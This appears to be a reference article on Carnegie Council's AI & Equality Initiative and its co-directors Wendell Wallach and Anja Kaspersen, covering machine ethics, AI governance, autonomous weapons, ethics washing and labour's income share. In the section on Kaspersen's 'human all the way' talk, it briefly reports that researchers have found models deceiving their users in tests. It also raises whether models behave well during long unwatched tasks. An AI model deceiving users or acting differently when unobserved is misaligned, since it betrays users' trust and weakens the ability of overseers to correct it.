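# Wendell Wallach and Anja Kaspersen as co-directors of Carnegie Council's Artificial Intelligence &amp; Equality Initiative

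## The initiative and what Wendell Wallach brought to it

Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs is an independent nonprofit in New York that has organised discussion and research on the ethics of world politics since shortly before the First World War. (The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace is a separate body.) From 2019 to 2024 the Council ran the Artificial Intelligence & Equality Initiative (AIEI), a programme on how artificial intelligence (AI) affects inequality. Its co-directors were Wendell Wallach, an American scholar best known for a book on whether machines can make moral decisions, and Anja Kaspersen, a Norwegian former diplomat who had directed the UN's disarmament office in Geneva.

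The initiative's guiding question was whether AI makes people more equal or less. According to Carnegie Council's *Artificial Intelligence & Equality Initiative*, a web page still online after the programme ended, inequality has many political, economic and cultural causes. AI adds to them because it spreads quickly through many industries and lets firms that own large stores of data gain power, though some applications may reduce inequality. The Council set the initiative five aims: start an inclusive dialogue, build a community across disciplines and generations, give people who decide on the use of AI a forum, hold open conversations, and turn ethics into a practical tool for decisions. None of these commits anyone to a law, a standard or a numerical target, so it is hard to say how far the initiative succeeded. It produced mostly discussion and writing, through a podcast, essays, an advisory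 board, and workshops in Paris and Geneva in 2023 on the international governance of AI.

Accounts of who founded the initiative differ. When Carnegie Council (2021) announced its programmes for that year, it named Wallach and Kaspersen as the initiative's leaders but did not name a founder. According to the biography in World Economic Forum's *Anja Kaspersen*, they founded it together, while a published biography of Wallach credits him as founder and Kaspersen as co-director. The two were therefore leading it jointly by February 2021, but it is uncertain whether Wallach founded it alone. Wallach's fellowship at the Council ran from 2020 to 2024, and the earliest podcasts on the Council's page date from May 2020, so 2019 probably marks a planning stage. The Council gives no reason for the closure in 2024 and says that it continues to work on emerging technology.

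### From software to moral machines

Wallach came to the ethics of technology from business. He had founded and run two computer consulting companies, Farpoint Solutions and Omnia Consulting, whose clients included PepsiCo International and the State of Connecticut, according to The Hastings Center (2015). In 2001 he handed the companies over to partners and employees because he wanted to write books. He was then invited to a new working group on technology and ethics at Yale University, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Bonnie Kaplan had started. After Bostrom left and Kaplan had an accident, Wallach became chair in 2005 and held the position for at least ten years.

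Wallach met Colin Allen, a philosopher of cognitive science, at a conference in Baden-Baden. With Iva Smit, a consultant, they began to work on what became known as machine ethics, the study of whether and how machines can take moral considerations into account when they act. Others were then working on what the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky called "friendly AI". In the Future of Life Institute's *Machine Ethics and AI Governance with Wendell Wallach* (2019), Wallach explained that the friendly-AI writers started from a machine far cleverer than people and asked how to tame it, while the machine ethicists asked what first steps a programmer could take with the computers of the day.

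The resulting book, *Moral machines* (Wallach and Allen, 2009), called the software of its time "ethically blind" because no explicit moral reasoning entered its decisions. The book's central chart has two axes, a machine's autonomy and its sensitivity to moral considerations. A hammer sits at zero on both, while a thermostat has a little of each because it registers a change and responds to it. Wallach and Allen marked off three regions further out.

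In the first, operational morality, designers can anticipate nearly every situation the machine will meet and program its responses in advance, so its values are those of the designers or their employer. Functional morality applies when designers can't anticipate enough. A self-driving car, for example, will meet situations that nobody listed, so it needs its own routine for evaluating them. Full moral agency, the outermost region, is what people ordinarily attribute to a responsible adult. Wallach and Allen treated it as a distant aspiration and concentrated on the middle region. A scholarly reviewer of *Moral Machines* approved, since requiring full conscious agency would have ruled out artificial moral agents (machines whose choices are shaped by moral considerations) before the inquiry began.

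The book distinguishes two ways to build such an agent. Top-down designs start from an explicit moral theory, while bottom-up designs learn or evolve from examples. The book favours hybrids of the two. The runaway trolley is a convenient test. It appears in the book, and Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) had already used it to introduce the subject in *Why Machine Ethics?*. Suppose a computer is driving a trolley towards five workers and can steer it onto a branch line, where it will kill one.

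A top-down computer instructed to minimise deaths would steer the trolley towards one person to save five, but one with a rule against any action that kills a person would stay on course and let the five die. Somebody has to choose between these theories before the trolley is put into service, and philosophers have not agreed on which to choose. The computer must also recognise the facts to which its rule applies. Wallach's favourite illustration comes from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human or let one come to harm. A battlefield robot that saw a surgeon lean over a soldier with a knife would follow this law by attacking the surgeon, unless it understood surgery.

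A bottom-up computer has no theory. It has learned from many human verdicts on similar cases, and since most people approve of steering towards the one person, it probably steers that way. Most people reject pushing a bystander in front of the trolley, even when that is the only way to stop it. Whether the computer's answer matches theirs depends on which features of its examples it picked up, and its designers may not know.

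In a hybrid, the trained response handles the few seconds available, explicit principles can veto it (such as a rule against using a person as a brake), and a slower review afterwards adjusts both. Allen described moral agency in these terms in an interview in *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), saying that we can ask some questions before we act and must return to the others later to do better next time. He added that engineers were a long way from building anything so sophisticated.

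### Whether anyone should build them

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins challenged the reasons machine ethicists give for building such agents. They argued that a robot can work in a morally charged place such as a hospital without having moral decisions to make, as a therapy dog does, so the claim that robots will inevitably enter such places does not justify making them moral agents. Nor does the aim of preventing harm, since safety engineers already do that and the word "moral" adds nothing to their work. And if a machine is so complex that its makers cannot foresee its behaviour, they should keep it out of settings where it can hurt people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins wanted commercial development of artificial moral agents to stop until someone offered better reasons for it.

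The machine ethicists had already partly conceded the point about safety. *From Asimov's laws to real world challenges* treats operational morality as an extension of the engineer's ordinary concern with safe controls. The best reply concerns functional morality, where nobody can list the hazards beforehand. Keeping unpredictable machines away from people would work if somebody enforced it, but companies release them anyway. In practice, then, the comparison is between a machine with part of a moral capacity and a machine with none, as Allen argued in 2010. This seems right, but it does not establish that the partial capacity is safer, because people may put too much trust in a machine that appears to have scruples.

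In May 2022 Wallach and Kaspersen interviewed Colin Allen on the initiative's podcast about progress in building moral machines. Wallach says in Carnegie Council's *Any Progress in Building Moral Machines* that nobody had seriously tried to build a machine that makes moral judgments until a program called Delphi appeared. (He attributes it to OpenAI, but it came from the Allen Institute for AI, which has no connection with Colin Allen.) Its developers trained a language model on human verdicts about everyday situations. Users could type in a scenario and get one of about twenty or thirty answers, such as "it's okay". They soon got answers that condemned mashing potatoes "violently" to feed one's children and accepted genocide if it saved enough people. When Allen asked about putting a system like Delphi on the internet, the answer was disapproving. The developers had considered top-down designs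 but rejected them on the grounds that philosophers had tried for centuries without success, and chose an entirely bottom-up design instead. They never considered a hybrid, which Allen had been recommending since 2000.

Delphi is good evidence that a purely bottom-up system from 2021 could fail in ways that people in the field had predicted, but it isn't evidence that a hybrid would have done well. When an interviewer asked Wallach in 2019 for working examples of machine ethics, he said there really wasn't much.

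Wallach and Allen also admitted on the podcast that Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, had found a gap in the book. She had asked why they concentrated on autonomous machines when people and machines work together in arrangements that people design. Allen did not fully agree with her, though. He had come to think that in most such arrangements the machine stays "fundamentally dumb" and the people adapt, often without noticing, as when they change how they speak so that a voice assistant will understand them. (Stenseke's later doctoral thesis makes the related argument that designers should begin from the human practice in which the machine is to work.) The conversation also revealed a disagreement that the book had obscured. Allen believes that full moral machines are possible in principle, while Wallach doubts that computers can have some of the capacities that refined moral judgment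 needs.

That doubt helps explain the direction of Wallach's later work. If machines will not supply the judgment, the people and institutions around them must.

### The Hastings workshops

Wallach first tried to act on this by introducing researchers to one another. In 2015 he attended a conference in Puerto Rico held by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. AI researchers there were discussing "value alignment", or how to make an AI system's goals match human values, and most of them did not know that machine ethics existed. Wallach applied to the institute for a grant and received $180,000 for three workshops at The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute north of New York City that had just made him a senior advisor. The AI researchers Stuart Russell and Bart Selman and the law professor Gary Marchant joined him as co-chairs.

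Twenty-five people came to the first meeting, in April 2016, including representatives of the engineers' association IEEE, the US Office of Naval Research and the World Economic Forum. The second, that autumn, brought in more scientists and dealt with value alignment directly. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Wendell Wallach*, reports that participants were divided between those who thought the problem nearly solved and those who doubted that it had a solution. Wallach thought that computer scientists underrate the difficulty and philosophers overrate it. He imagined a system whose goals depend on 100,000 considerations. AI researchers might think of 50,000 or 60,000 by themselves, but would need people trained in ethics to find the rest. In December 2018, Wallach, Selman and Russell presented the project's findings in New York, at Carnegie Council's *Control and Responsible Innovation of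 Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

Kumar's optimistic account calls for some caution, because Wallach said that the most valuable results would be hard to quantify and Kumar was writing for the body that had paid for the workshops. But one tangible result was a pilot project for the international governance of AI, which Marchant and Wallach proposed. Nearly everyone at the first workshop agreed to work on it, and the IEEE, the UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross later signed on as partners.

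### Steering a technology in time

The idea behind that pilot comes from Wallach's second book, *A Dangerous Master*. He launched it at the Council on its publication day in June 2015, some years before the initiative existed. In his talk at the launch, he predicted that new technology would cause dramatically more social disruptions, economic crises and personal tragedies over the next twenty years (Carnegie Council, *A Dangerous Master*, 2015).

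One of his reasons was complexity. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, three components failed at once. The engineers had planned for each failure but not for that combination, and they could not have checked every combination. The other main reason was the pacing problem, the gap between a technology and the rules meant to govern it when the technology develops faster. This gap worsens a problem David Collingridge described in 1980. He pointed out that a technology is easiest to control early on, when nobody knows what harm it will do, and that by the time the harm is clear, the technology is too entrenched to change.

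Wallach thinks this is too stark. He sees inflection points between "too early to know" and "too late to act", moments when a small change of course leads to a very different outcome years later. His examples were health authorities' preparations after outbreaks of bird flu and swine flu, and the US Supreme Court's 2013 decision that nobody may patent human genes. The court decision is the stronger example because it changed the course of the field even though, by the estimate he cited, companies and universities had already patented 44 per cent of human genes. The flu example looks weaker now, because Wallach said the preparations had significantly lowered the chance of a great pandemic, and COVID-19 arrived within five years.

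Wallach and Marchant proposed that "governance coordinating committees", one for each emerging field, watch for these moments. A committee would monitor its field, bring the interested parties together, and list the problems that nobody was handling. For each problem it would first seek a technical fix, then something companies could do themselves, then soft law, and finally legislation. Soft law consists of standards, codes of conduct, laboratory procedures, insurance conditions and other guidelines that set expectations but that governments do not directly enforce. It is quick to write and easy to discard when the technology changes, but a company can usually ignore it without penalty.

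Wallach raised most of the obvious objections himself. He asked where a committee would get its authority, who would choose its members and pay for it, and to whom it would answer. He did not answer these questions in the talk, but said that something of the kind was needed and that people had solved hard problems before. Later, in a new preface to *A Dangerous Master*, Wallach (2024) complained of "corporate capture", in which leading AI companies steer legislators towards rules that suit them and shut out smaller rivals. A committee that had no enforcement power and was meant to avoid regulation where possible would also be easy to capture.

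By Wallach's account, people told him the proposal was a great idea and that somebody should do it, but nobody took it up. It came closest to adoption in 2019, when a UN panel on digital cooperation, which he advised, recommended a similar "network of networks". He then tried to advance the idea himself through an International Congress for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence, planned for Prague on 16–18 April 2020. Six expert workshops were to identify promising mechanisms, and a broad assembly with strong Chinese representation and people from countries usually left out would vote on them. Because of the pandemic, the Council instead hosted a much smaller online event in 2021. The initiative took up international governance in its own programme, and that work led to a framework in 2023.

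### Accuracy and predictability in weapons

Wallach applied the same worry about complex systems to lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. In April 2016 he testified in Geneva before a meeting of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty under which governments discuss such arms. He argued that more autonomy and machine learning can make a weapon more accurate at particular tasks while making its overall behaviour harder to predict. Accuracy is an average over the situations that testers tried, so an accurate weapon can still behave unpredictably in situations they did not try. It may make fewer errors but make ones that no commander expected, and the danger grows with the power of its munitions.

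The main argument for autonomous weapons, made by the roboticist Ron Arkin, is that robots could obey the laws of war more reliably than frightened or vengeful soldiers do. Wallach thought this might be true in very tightly constrained circumstances, but that nobody knew how to make a robot tell a villager from a fighter dressed as one. But he was sceptical of a conventional arms-control treaty, because the difference between a weapon that needs a human decision and one that doesn't may be a few lines of code, which its owner can restore after the inspectors leave. He wanted governments instead to declare that a machine's decision to kill is evil in itself, as they have come to regard slavery.

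### An answer on inequality

Wallach had a view on technology and inequality before the initiative began. Asked about inequality at the 2015 launch, he compared General Motors, Ford and Chrysler in 1990, which he said had $36 billion in profits and over a million workers, with Apple, Facebook and Google, which he said had more than $1 trillion in profits and 137,000 workers. The sums are far too large to be profits and match the companies' stock-market values, but the contrast in jobs stands. He blamed the distribution of wealth under capitalism more than the technology.

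He explained the mechanism in Carnegie Council's *Creative Reflections on the History & Role of AI Ethics* (2021), a podcast with Kaspersen. When a robot takes over a job, he said, all the productivity gains from that job go to the owners of capital and none to labour. By his figures, the richest tenth of Americans held 84 per cent of financial assets. "All" is too strong, since customers may gain through lower prices, but with ownership so concentrated, a shift in that direction is plausible. In Carnegie Council's *The Intersection of AI, Ethics, & Humanity, with Wendell Wallach* (June 2024), he said that, from what he could see, everything going on in AI was making inequality worse. He also conceded that his 2015 book had said too little about technology and power.

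### Moral judgment in 2026

In the same interview Wallach described testing large language models on basic ethical decisions that a high-school student would get right. He called the results "pretty mixed" and would not have let GPT-4 make such decisions without human review. He returned to the subject in 2026, in a talk that the UN library in Geneva published on 19 March and in a 15 April podcast with Adam Ford entitled *Can AI Be Moral?*. His position had changed little. He held that generative models still struggle with moral decisions and that their progress has not answered the core questions about morality.

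By December 2026, the models work as agents, alone or in teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Developers such as Anthropic train them on written principles as well as on human text and human ratings, which is roughly the hybrid that Wallach and Allen recommended. A current model would not condemn someone for mashing potatoes. If Wallach's claim is that such systems cannot give a sensible verdict on an ordinary moral case, it is out of date. The remaining worry is whether a model that judges well in conversation also behaves well through a long task that nobody is watching, which is the problem of functional morality as he and Allen posed it in 2009.

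Since about 2022, Wallach has also been developing what he calls "tradeoff ethics", on the premise that human moral intelligence needs an upgrade to cope with AI, climate change and failing trust in institutions. He said in 2024 that every choice about a technology has downsides that the people making it are overlooking, and that it is not enough to pick the greatest good for the greatest number. They must also ask what happens to those with the least, and take responsibility for reducing the harm. Today's AI models can already help identify who might be harmed, since they can list the likely losers from a policy in seconds. Wallach leaves responsibility for reducing that harm with the people and companies that deploy the models.

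## What Anja Kaspersen brought to it

Kaspersen had built her career in the kind of institutions Wallach was trying to persuade. After starting out in retail and transport, she worked for the United Nations on peacekeeping and humanitarian affairs, for the European Union on elections, and for the Norwegian government as a diplomat. She also directed the UN programme at the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs. A biography published by Applied Machine Learning Days, a Swiss conference, credits her with a central part in Norway's partnership with ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. ASEAN accepted Norway as a partner in August 2015, after she had left for another job, so her part must have been in the preparation.

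That job was at the World Economic Forum, the Swiss foundation that brings ministers and company heads together at Davos. According to the Forum, she led its work on geopolitics and international security from 2014, and her portfolio included cyber security and the Arctic. She then moved to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which protects victims of war and promotes the laws of war. As its head of strategic engagement and new technologies, she was responsible for helping it understand how cyber operations and AI might affect its humanitarian work.

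In 2017 Kaspersen became director of the Geneva branch of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs and deputy secretary-general of the Conference on Disarmament. The Conference is a standing body of 65 states that negotiates global disarmament treaties. It decides by consensus, so a single member can block a treaty, or even the programme of work needed to start negotiating one. In 1996 India blocked the treaty banning nuclear tests, and the treaty's supporters had to take the text to the UN General Assembly, which could adopt it by majority vote. The Conference has not produced a treaty since. Kaspersen's office organised its meetings and advised whoever chaired them, but she had no vote.

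The talks on lethal autonomous weapons at which Wallach testified in 2016 belong to a different treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members also meet in Geneva. Its protocols restrict particular arms, such as mines and blinding lasers, so a protocol on autonomous weapons would fit its design. States had met there on the subject five times by April 2018, according to Wareham (2018), who was speaking for a coalition that wants a ban. At that April's meeting, Kaspersen read out an address from Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, *Remarks of USG/HR Nakamitsu at 2nd Formal Meeting of GGE* (2018), and she read out another in August. The addresses show that she attended, but they were Nakamitsu's and are poor evidence of what Kaspersen herself thought.

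This convention also works by consensus. In 2018 its expert group agreed on "possible guiding principles", which António Guterres welcomed in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Welcomes Consensus on Possible Guiding Principles*. Eight years later the members had still not begun to negotiate a treaty. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report of a conference in November 2026. The members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left its content and legal status open. The 128 countries will keep talking until 2028, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*.

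Defenders of consensus usually argue that military powers would ignore a treaty adopted against their wishes. They have a point, since the United States, Russia and China all stayed out of the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which its supporters negotiated outside the convention. But the ban still led most of the world's governments to give up the weapon. Kaspersen came to the initiative with first-hand knowledge of the consensus procedure, which often produces no rules but gives those it does produce wide acceptance.

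Kaspersen was still at the UN in September 2019 and was leading the initiative with Wallach by February 2021. For part of her time at Carnegie Council she was also a director at IEEE, which later published the 2023 framework with the Council. Before the initiative, her signed publications were mostly about peace operations, but while at the UN she published a personal pledge with International Gender Champions, a network of senior officials, to "bridge the gaps between disarmament policy and emerging fields" in science and technology.

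### "Human all the way"

Kaspersen set out her own position most fully in September 2021, at a two-day forum on "future intelligence" at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva (CERN, *Sparking the future of artificial intelligence*). In the published text, *Ethics and Fairness in AI* (Kaspersen, 2021), her first objection was to the habit of presenting AI as something that evolves along its own path. "It is human all the way," she said, meaning that every bias, value and opportunity in an AI system comes from people.

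Carnegie Council's summary of the talk goes further and warns against deterministic stories about technology that serve "co-opting interests". That phrase isn't in the talk, but the idea is close to what Kaspersen said. Such stories imply that nobody could have decided otherwise, so nobody is to blame and the people who profit from the present course need not defend it. She did attack the related claim that technology is apolitical. She thought it especially common among people without technical training, who do not see that every design contains somebody's values.

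Most of the talk concerned AI systems already in use. She said governments and companies were installing systems in health care, hiring, justice and defence that were good at finding correlations but understood neither causes nor consequences. This was fair to the scoring software of 2021, but it is out of date as a general statement about AI, since current models can trace the cause of a fault through a large program. During the pandemic, she said, public bodies had bought or outsourced so much that leading technology companies had effective control of many public services. The people most exposed to harm were the least able to object, either because they were offline or because organisers invited them to discussions without giving them any part in the decision. She used the term "ethics washing" for debates on AI ethics that leave out this kind of inequality and so give a reassuring but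 false impression that someone is dealing with the ethical problems.

The talk's claim that people are in control needs qualifying. People make all the decisions, but that doesn't mean any of them can change the outcome. A company or an army that would prefer to go slowly may go fast because it expects a rival to. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, described this pressure in a later interview with 80,000 Hours. Stock-trading programs already act within milliseconds, too quickly for anyone to intervene, and have caused sudden crashes. Scharre fears a "flash war" that escalates in the same way. The technology doesn't make this inevitable, though it may seem inevitable to each side. Only a rule that binds both sides would help, which is a good reason to ask, as Kaspersen did, who makes the rules.

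"Human all the way" also faces a technical difficulty, which Kaspersen partly acknowledged. She asked whether engineers can build AI systems that stop safely when circumstances change, and said the question was unsettled. Since then, researchers have found models that deceive their users in tests. Such a model is still a human product and its makers are still answerable for it, but they do not control it in the ordinary sense. The phrase is therefore more convincing as a claim about responsibility than as one about control.

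### The recommendations and the example of CERN

Kaspersen ended with five recommendations on turning principles into practice. People working on AI should grapple with their blind spots. They should ask whether they have the right forums, with the right leaders, and whether participants have any real influence. They should learn from CERN that collaboration can provide effective checks and balances. They should be clear about which aspects of ethics they are considering and which they are overlooking. Finally, they should be aware of whose rules, values and interests they are building into the technology.

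Four of these are questions for people to ask themselves. A company could answer all four sincerely and change nothing, and could then be accused of ethics washing. The recommendation about CERN is different because it points to an institution that exists and works.

CERN shows how rivals can check one another. Two separate teams run competing detectors on its largest accelerator, and each had independently found signs of the Higgs boson when they announced the discovery in 2012. Physicists from both sides of the Cold War worked there. But several conditions made this possible. No European country wanted to pay for such machines alone, and the results had little immediate commercial value. CERN's founding convention also rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public.

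AI meets few of these conditions. Its leading developers are companies that can pay for their own computers and would lose money by publishing their methods. Armed forces want the results. Governments also have less influence over research than they had when they founded CERN. In Carnegie Council's *AI & Warfare* (2024), a podcast with Kaspersen, Scharre said that the US Defense Department's share of the world's research spending had fallen from 36 per cent in 1960 to 3 per cent. War can interrupt cooperation even in physics. CERN ended its agreement with Russia in 2024 because of the invasion of Ukraine.

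A narrower version of the analogy is more promising. Rivals may share what makes a technology safer while keeping back what makes it more powerful. Scharre's example on the podcast was the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. He said the United States gave it to competitors to keep a rogue Soviet commander from using a Soviet bomb. He thought governments might find equivalents in AI, even for military systems. Sharing them would give governments some of CERN's mutual checking without a common laboratory. They would still have to agree on which knowledge is safe to share, and a method that makes a model more reliable may also make it more useful as a weapon.

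### The interviewer

The Scharre episode, from July 2024, is the best example of what Kaspersen's background added to the initiative's podcast. She and Scharre had known each other for years from the debate on autonomous weapons, and she asked about matters that would worry a diplomat or an officer, including procurement. In the past, she said, armed forces paid for new technology, and its makers had to show that it also had civilian uses. Now armed forces buy commercial AI whose makers have had no similar duty to show that it is safe for military use. "So procurement has become a strategic issue," she concluded, and Scharre agreed.

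Another was what officers call commander's intent. A soldier ordered to seize a hill because the enemy is on it will adjust if the enemy turns out to be on the next one. Kaspersen doubted that software which correlates information without understanding its context could do the same. "Are we at risk of making ourselves reliant on something that will become problematic?" she asked. Scharre said yes, absolutely, and pointed to the cyber security weaknesses that armed forces already have. He was less sure that machines would keep missing the intent behind an order. Older software followed fixed rules and could not grasp intent at all, but language models were beginning to, and he could imagine agents that carried out broad instructions.

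Kaspersen then asked whether a weapon could comply with the laws of war and still be harmful. Scharre said that weapons are meant to harm, and that the law is about whom they harm. A machine may learn to tell a rifle from a rake better than a soldier can, because the question has a factual answer. Whether the person holding the rifle is a lawful target depends on what that person has been doing and what is happening nearby, and Scharre expected people to keep making that judgment for some time. He was sure that armies could use autonomous weapons lawfully but doubted that all of them would want to. He recalled that the United States declared unrestricted submarine warfare within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, despite the misgivings about it after the First World War.

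This is a serious objection to relying on a treaty alone, and Scharre had others. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) had examined what makes military AI hard to control and what governments could do early to make control more likely. On the podcast, Scharre dismissed a ban on all AI or all autonomy as impractical. Kaspersen asked him for three things he would put into an international framework, and he began with independent testing of the most advanced commercial models. He ranked it above rules for autonomous weapons because he thought the risks were potentially much bigger.

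Near the end, Scharre described private meetings between experts from rival countries, which he had found constructive. He couldn't say more because the meetings depend on secrecy, so outsiders can't judge what they achieve. Kaspersen then said that earlier arms treaties took eight to sixteen years to put together, and "we do not have that time when it comes to AI". She attributed the slow progress to the fact that regular scientific dialogue was lost when the development of new technology moved from defence laboratories to companies, while diplomats understood less and less of the technology. She was glad to hear of efforts to revive that dialogue alongside the treaty talks. Scharre agreed that technical experts had to take part, because negotiators need to discuss AI as it exists and not just the idea of it.

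Other episodes also dealt with power and security. In November 2021, Kaspersen interviewed Kenneth Payne of King's College London about whether AI would make military doctrine obsolete and feed "new intense security dilemmas" (Carnegie Council, 2021). In a security dilemma, one state's defensive preparations alarm its neighbours into arming as well. In *Can We Code Power Responsibly?* (Carnegie Council, September 2023), she and the writer Carl Miller discussed what power is and who holds it when software shapes people's lives.

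Kaspersen usually hosted the episodes on war, which is the clearest difference between the two directors. Both covered work and ethics. Wallach interviewed Christina Colclough in November 2020 about AI as a tool for workers, and Kaspersen interviewed the president of a Norwegian technology union. In July 2021 she spoke without Wallach to Gary Marchant, his longtime collaborator, about soft law, as the listings from Carnegie Council show. The two directors together interviewed Colin Allen on moral machines and shared other episodes, including one on how public bodies buy AI and one with Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology. Kaspersen was the more active host towards the end, with four episodes between 27 June and 31 July 2024.

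### Two networks on one board

The initiative's advisory board had 46 members, whom Carnegie Council still lists on its *Artificial Intelligence & Equality Initiative* page. Several came from organisations where Kaspersen had worked. Michael Møller had been secretary-general of the Conference on Disarmament while she was deputy. Angela Kane had led the UN's disarmament work from 2012 to 2015 (Nastranis, *Nakamitsu's Choice As UN Disarmament Chief Is Significant*). Dominik Stillhart was at the ICRC and Konstantinos Karachalios at IEEE. The board also included scholars of AI and technology law from the circles in which Wallach had worked for years, including Marchant, Francesca Rossi of IBM and the roboticist Raja Chatila of Sorbonne University.

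These shared affiliations suggest who recruited whom but do not prove it. Chatila had led IEEE's work on the ethics of autonomous systems, so either director might have known him. Wallach also had institutional contacts, because the IEEE, the UN and the ICRC had become partners in the governance project that came out of his Hastings workshops. The safest conclusion is that Kaspersen had worked closely with at least one of these officials, Møller, and had been a colleague of others.

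The board was also unusually broad, with members from Jamaica, Japan and Burkina Faso as well as Europe and the United States. But its members only gave advice, whereas at CERN Kaspersen had asked for people to have a meaningful part in decisions.

### Work since the initiative

Kaspersen has stayed at IEEE, where she is responsible for AI and other new technologies in its work on global markets. In 2025 she joined a UN working group on data governance, according to her Wikipedia biography. The group brings together governments, companies, researchers and civil society, so it is closer to the mixed forum she called for at CERN than the Conference on Disarmament was. She also sits on INTERPOL's ethics committee and advises the Kofi Annan Foundation on digital technology, equity and democracy, according to the World Economic Forum.

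A photograph in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, published by the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, shows Kaspersen among speakers including Rachel Adams of the African Observatory on Responsible AI; Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist known for warning about uncontrollable AI; and Chris Painter of METR, which tests what advanced models can do.

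## Their joint criticism of AI ethics and the dispute over existential risk

By 2021 governments, companies and international bodies had published many sets of ethical principles for AI. In *Why Are We Failing at the Ethics of AI?*, a Carnegie Council essay from November 2021, Kaspersen and Wallach argued that the discussion of AI ethics had made little difference to how people used AI systems. Parts of the essay closely follow Kaspersen's talk at CERN two months earlier, and its passage on tradeoffs resembles an essay Wallach published alone in October.

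They gave three reasons for the failure. First, discussion was too narrow and started too late. It concentrated on development and deployment, although many problems arise while people are still deciding what to build. By the time a city debates whether its crime-prediction software is biased, for example, somebody has already chosen to predict crime from arrest records. Second, talk about ethics did not lead to action. Rules were unclear or missing, a few people made the decisions in private, and those who chose a system often didn't understand it and were dazzled by what was on offer. Third, the debate stayed among specialists, while the public learned about AI from science fiction. There was no agreed method for measuring how AI systems affect people, or even a shared vocabulary for discussing it.

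Kaspersen and Wallach's complaint that talk does not become action restates the failure more than it explains it. They mention a better explanation in passing, which is that a few people hold the power to decide and their commercial and political interests diverge. Kaspersen and Wallach emphasized this point much more in 2023.

### Ethics washing and what a tradeoff leaves out

At CERN, Kaspersen had already spoken of "ethics washing". In the November essay, she and Wallach added that a company deals publicly with some ethical questions and skips the more fundamental ones so that it can press on with a system that makes existing problems worse. For instance, a firm might test its hiring software for racial bias without asking whether software should reject applicants no person has considered. *We're failing at the ethics of AI*, a version of the essay that the World Economic Forum published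 in January 2022, calls this practice "the theater of ethics".

In Carnegie Council's *Are You Actually Interested in the Ethics of AI?* (2021), Wallach recalled that business schools began teaching ethics in the hope that graduates would behave better. In his view, the courses instead taught students to argue convincingly that their business is ethical, even when it isn't. He feared the same in AI, and gave the example of an advisory board with the right mix of gender and geography that never raises a difficult question.

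The charge is hard to prove because outsiders can't easily tell a sincere but weak effort from an insincere one. A fair test would be whether a company's ethics process has ever stopped or changed a product.

Every choice involves a tradeoff, and discussion usually ends once somebody has chosen. In the November essay, Kaspersen and Wallach held that oversight must then turn to the considerations that the chosen option does not accommodate. Suppose a hospital sets its scan-reading software to catch nearly every tumour, which also produces more false alarms and leads to needless biopsies for some healthy patients. Under this kind of oversight, the hospital would record the expected harm when it makes the choice, count the biopsies, and pay for a second reading of doubtful scans. The record would also give a later inspector something to check, which a general commitment to "fairness" does not.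 Wallach's later "tradeoff ethics" developed from the same idea.

### Who wins and who loses

Their criticism sharpened in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In Carnegie Council's *Now is the Moment for a Systemic Reset* (2023), Kaspersen and Wallach wrote that AI ethics had focused on how AI will change what it means to be human and how to manage its benefits and harms, but had neglected who wins and who loses when companies deploy AI throughout the economy. They blamed "social silences", a term they took from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu and the anthropologist Gillian Tett for matters people treat as taboo or do not discuss openly. Their examples included job losses, the erosion of privacy and the exclusion of many groups from decisions about AI. They also extended the idea of ethics washing to rules, warning of "governance invisibility cloaks", guidelines that appear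 to address a problem while helping people ignore it.

Job losses are a poor example of a subject met with silence, since Wallach himself called technological unemployment a two-century-old concern four months later. The "reset" is also vague, because Kaspersen and Wallach asked what taxes would discourage firms from replacing workers and how governments could compensate those who lose out, but did not propose answers.

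Their central economic claim, which is specific enough to test, is that owners of capital take all the gains from an automated job. Wallach had said the same on the podcast in 2021. They added that workers in earlier industrial revolutions had shared in the gains through better jobs and wages.

Recent American figures seem to support them. Employees' pay was 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), while corporate profits were a record share. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* also reports a record low, using a different measure.

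But the decline began long before generative AI. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, in Liberty Street Economics' *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), found that labour's share stayed near 63 per cent through the late twentieth century and started falling in the early 2000s. Its latest drop, to 1.6 percentage points below its pre-pandemic level, resembles those in earlier economic recoveries. Roytburg's *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (2026) reports that the economist Gregory Daco thinks the recent productivity gains also predate AI. Economists disagree about how much of the long decline to attribute to automation, workers' weaker bargaining power, or changes in how businesses record income, according to International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026).

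Pay can also rise while labour's share falls. The average wage equals output per worker multiplied by labour's share. If output per worker is 100 and labour's share is 60 per cent, the wage is 60. Suppose automation raises output per worker to 120 and cuts the share to 55 per cent. The wage rises to 66 and the owners' income from 40 to 54, so workers receive 6 of the extra 20.

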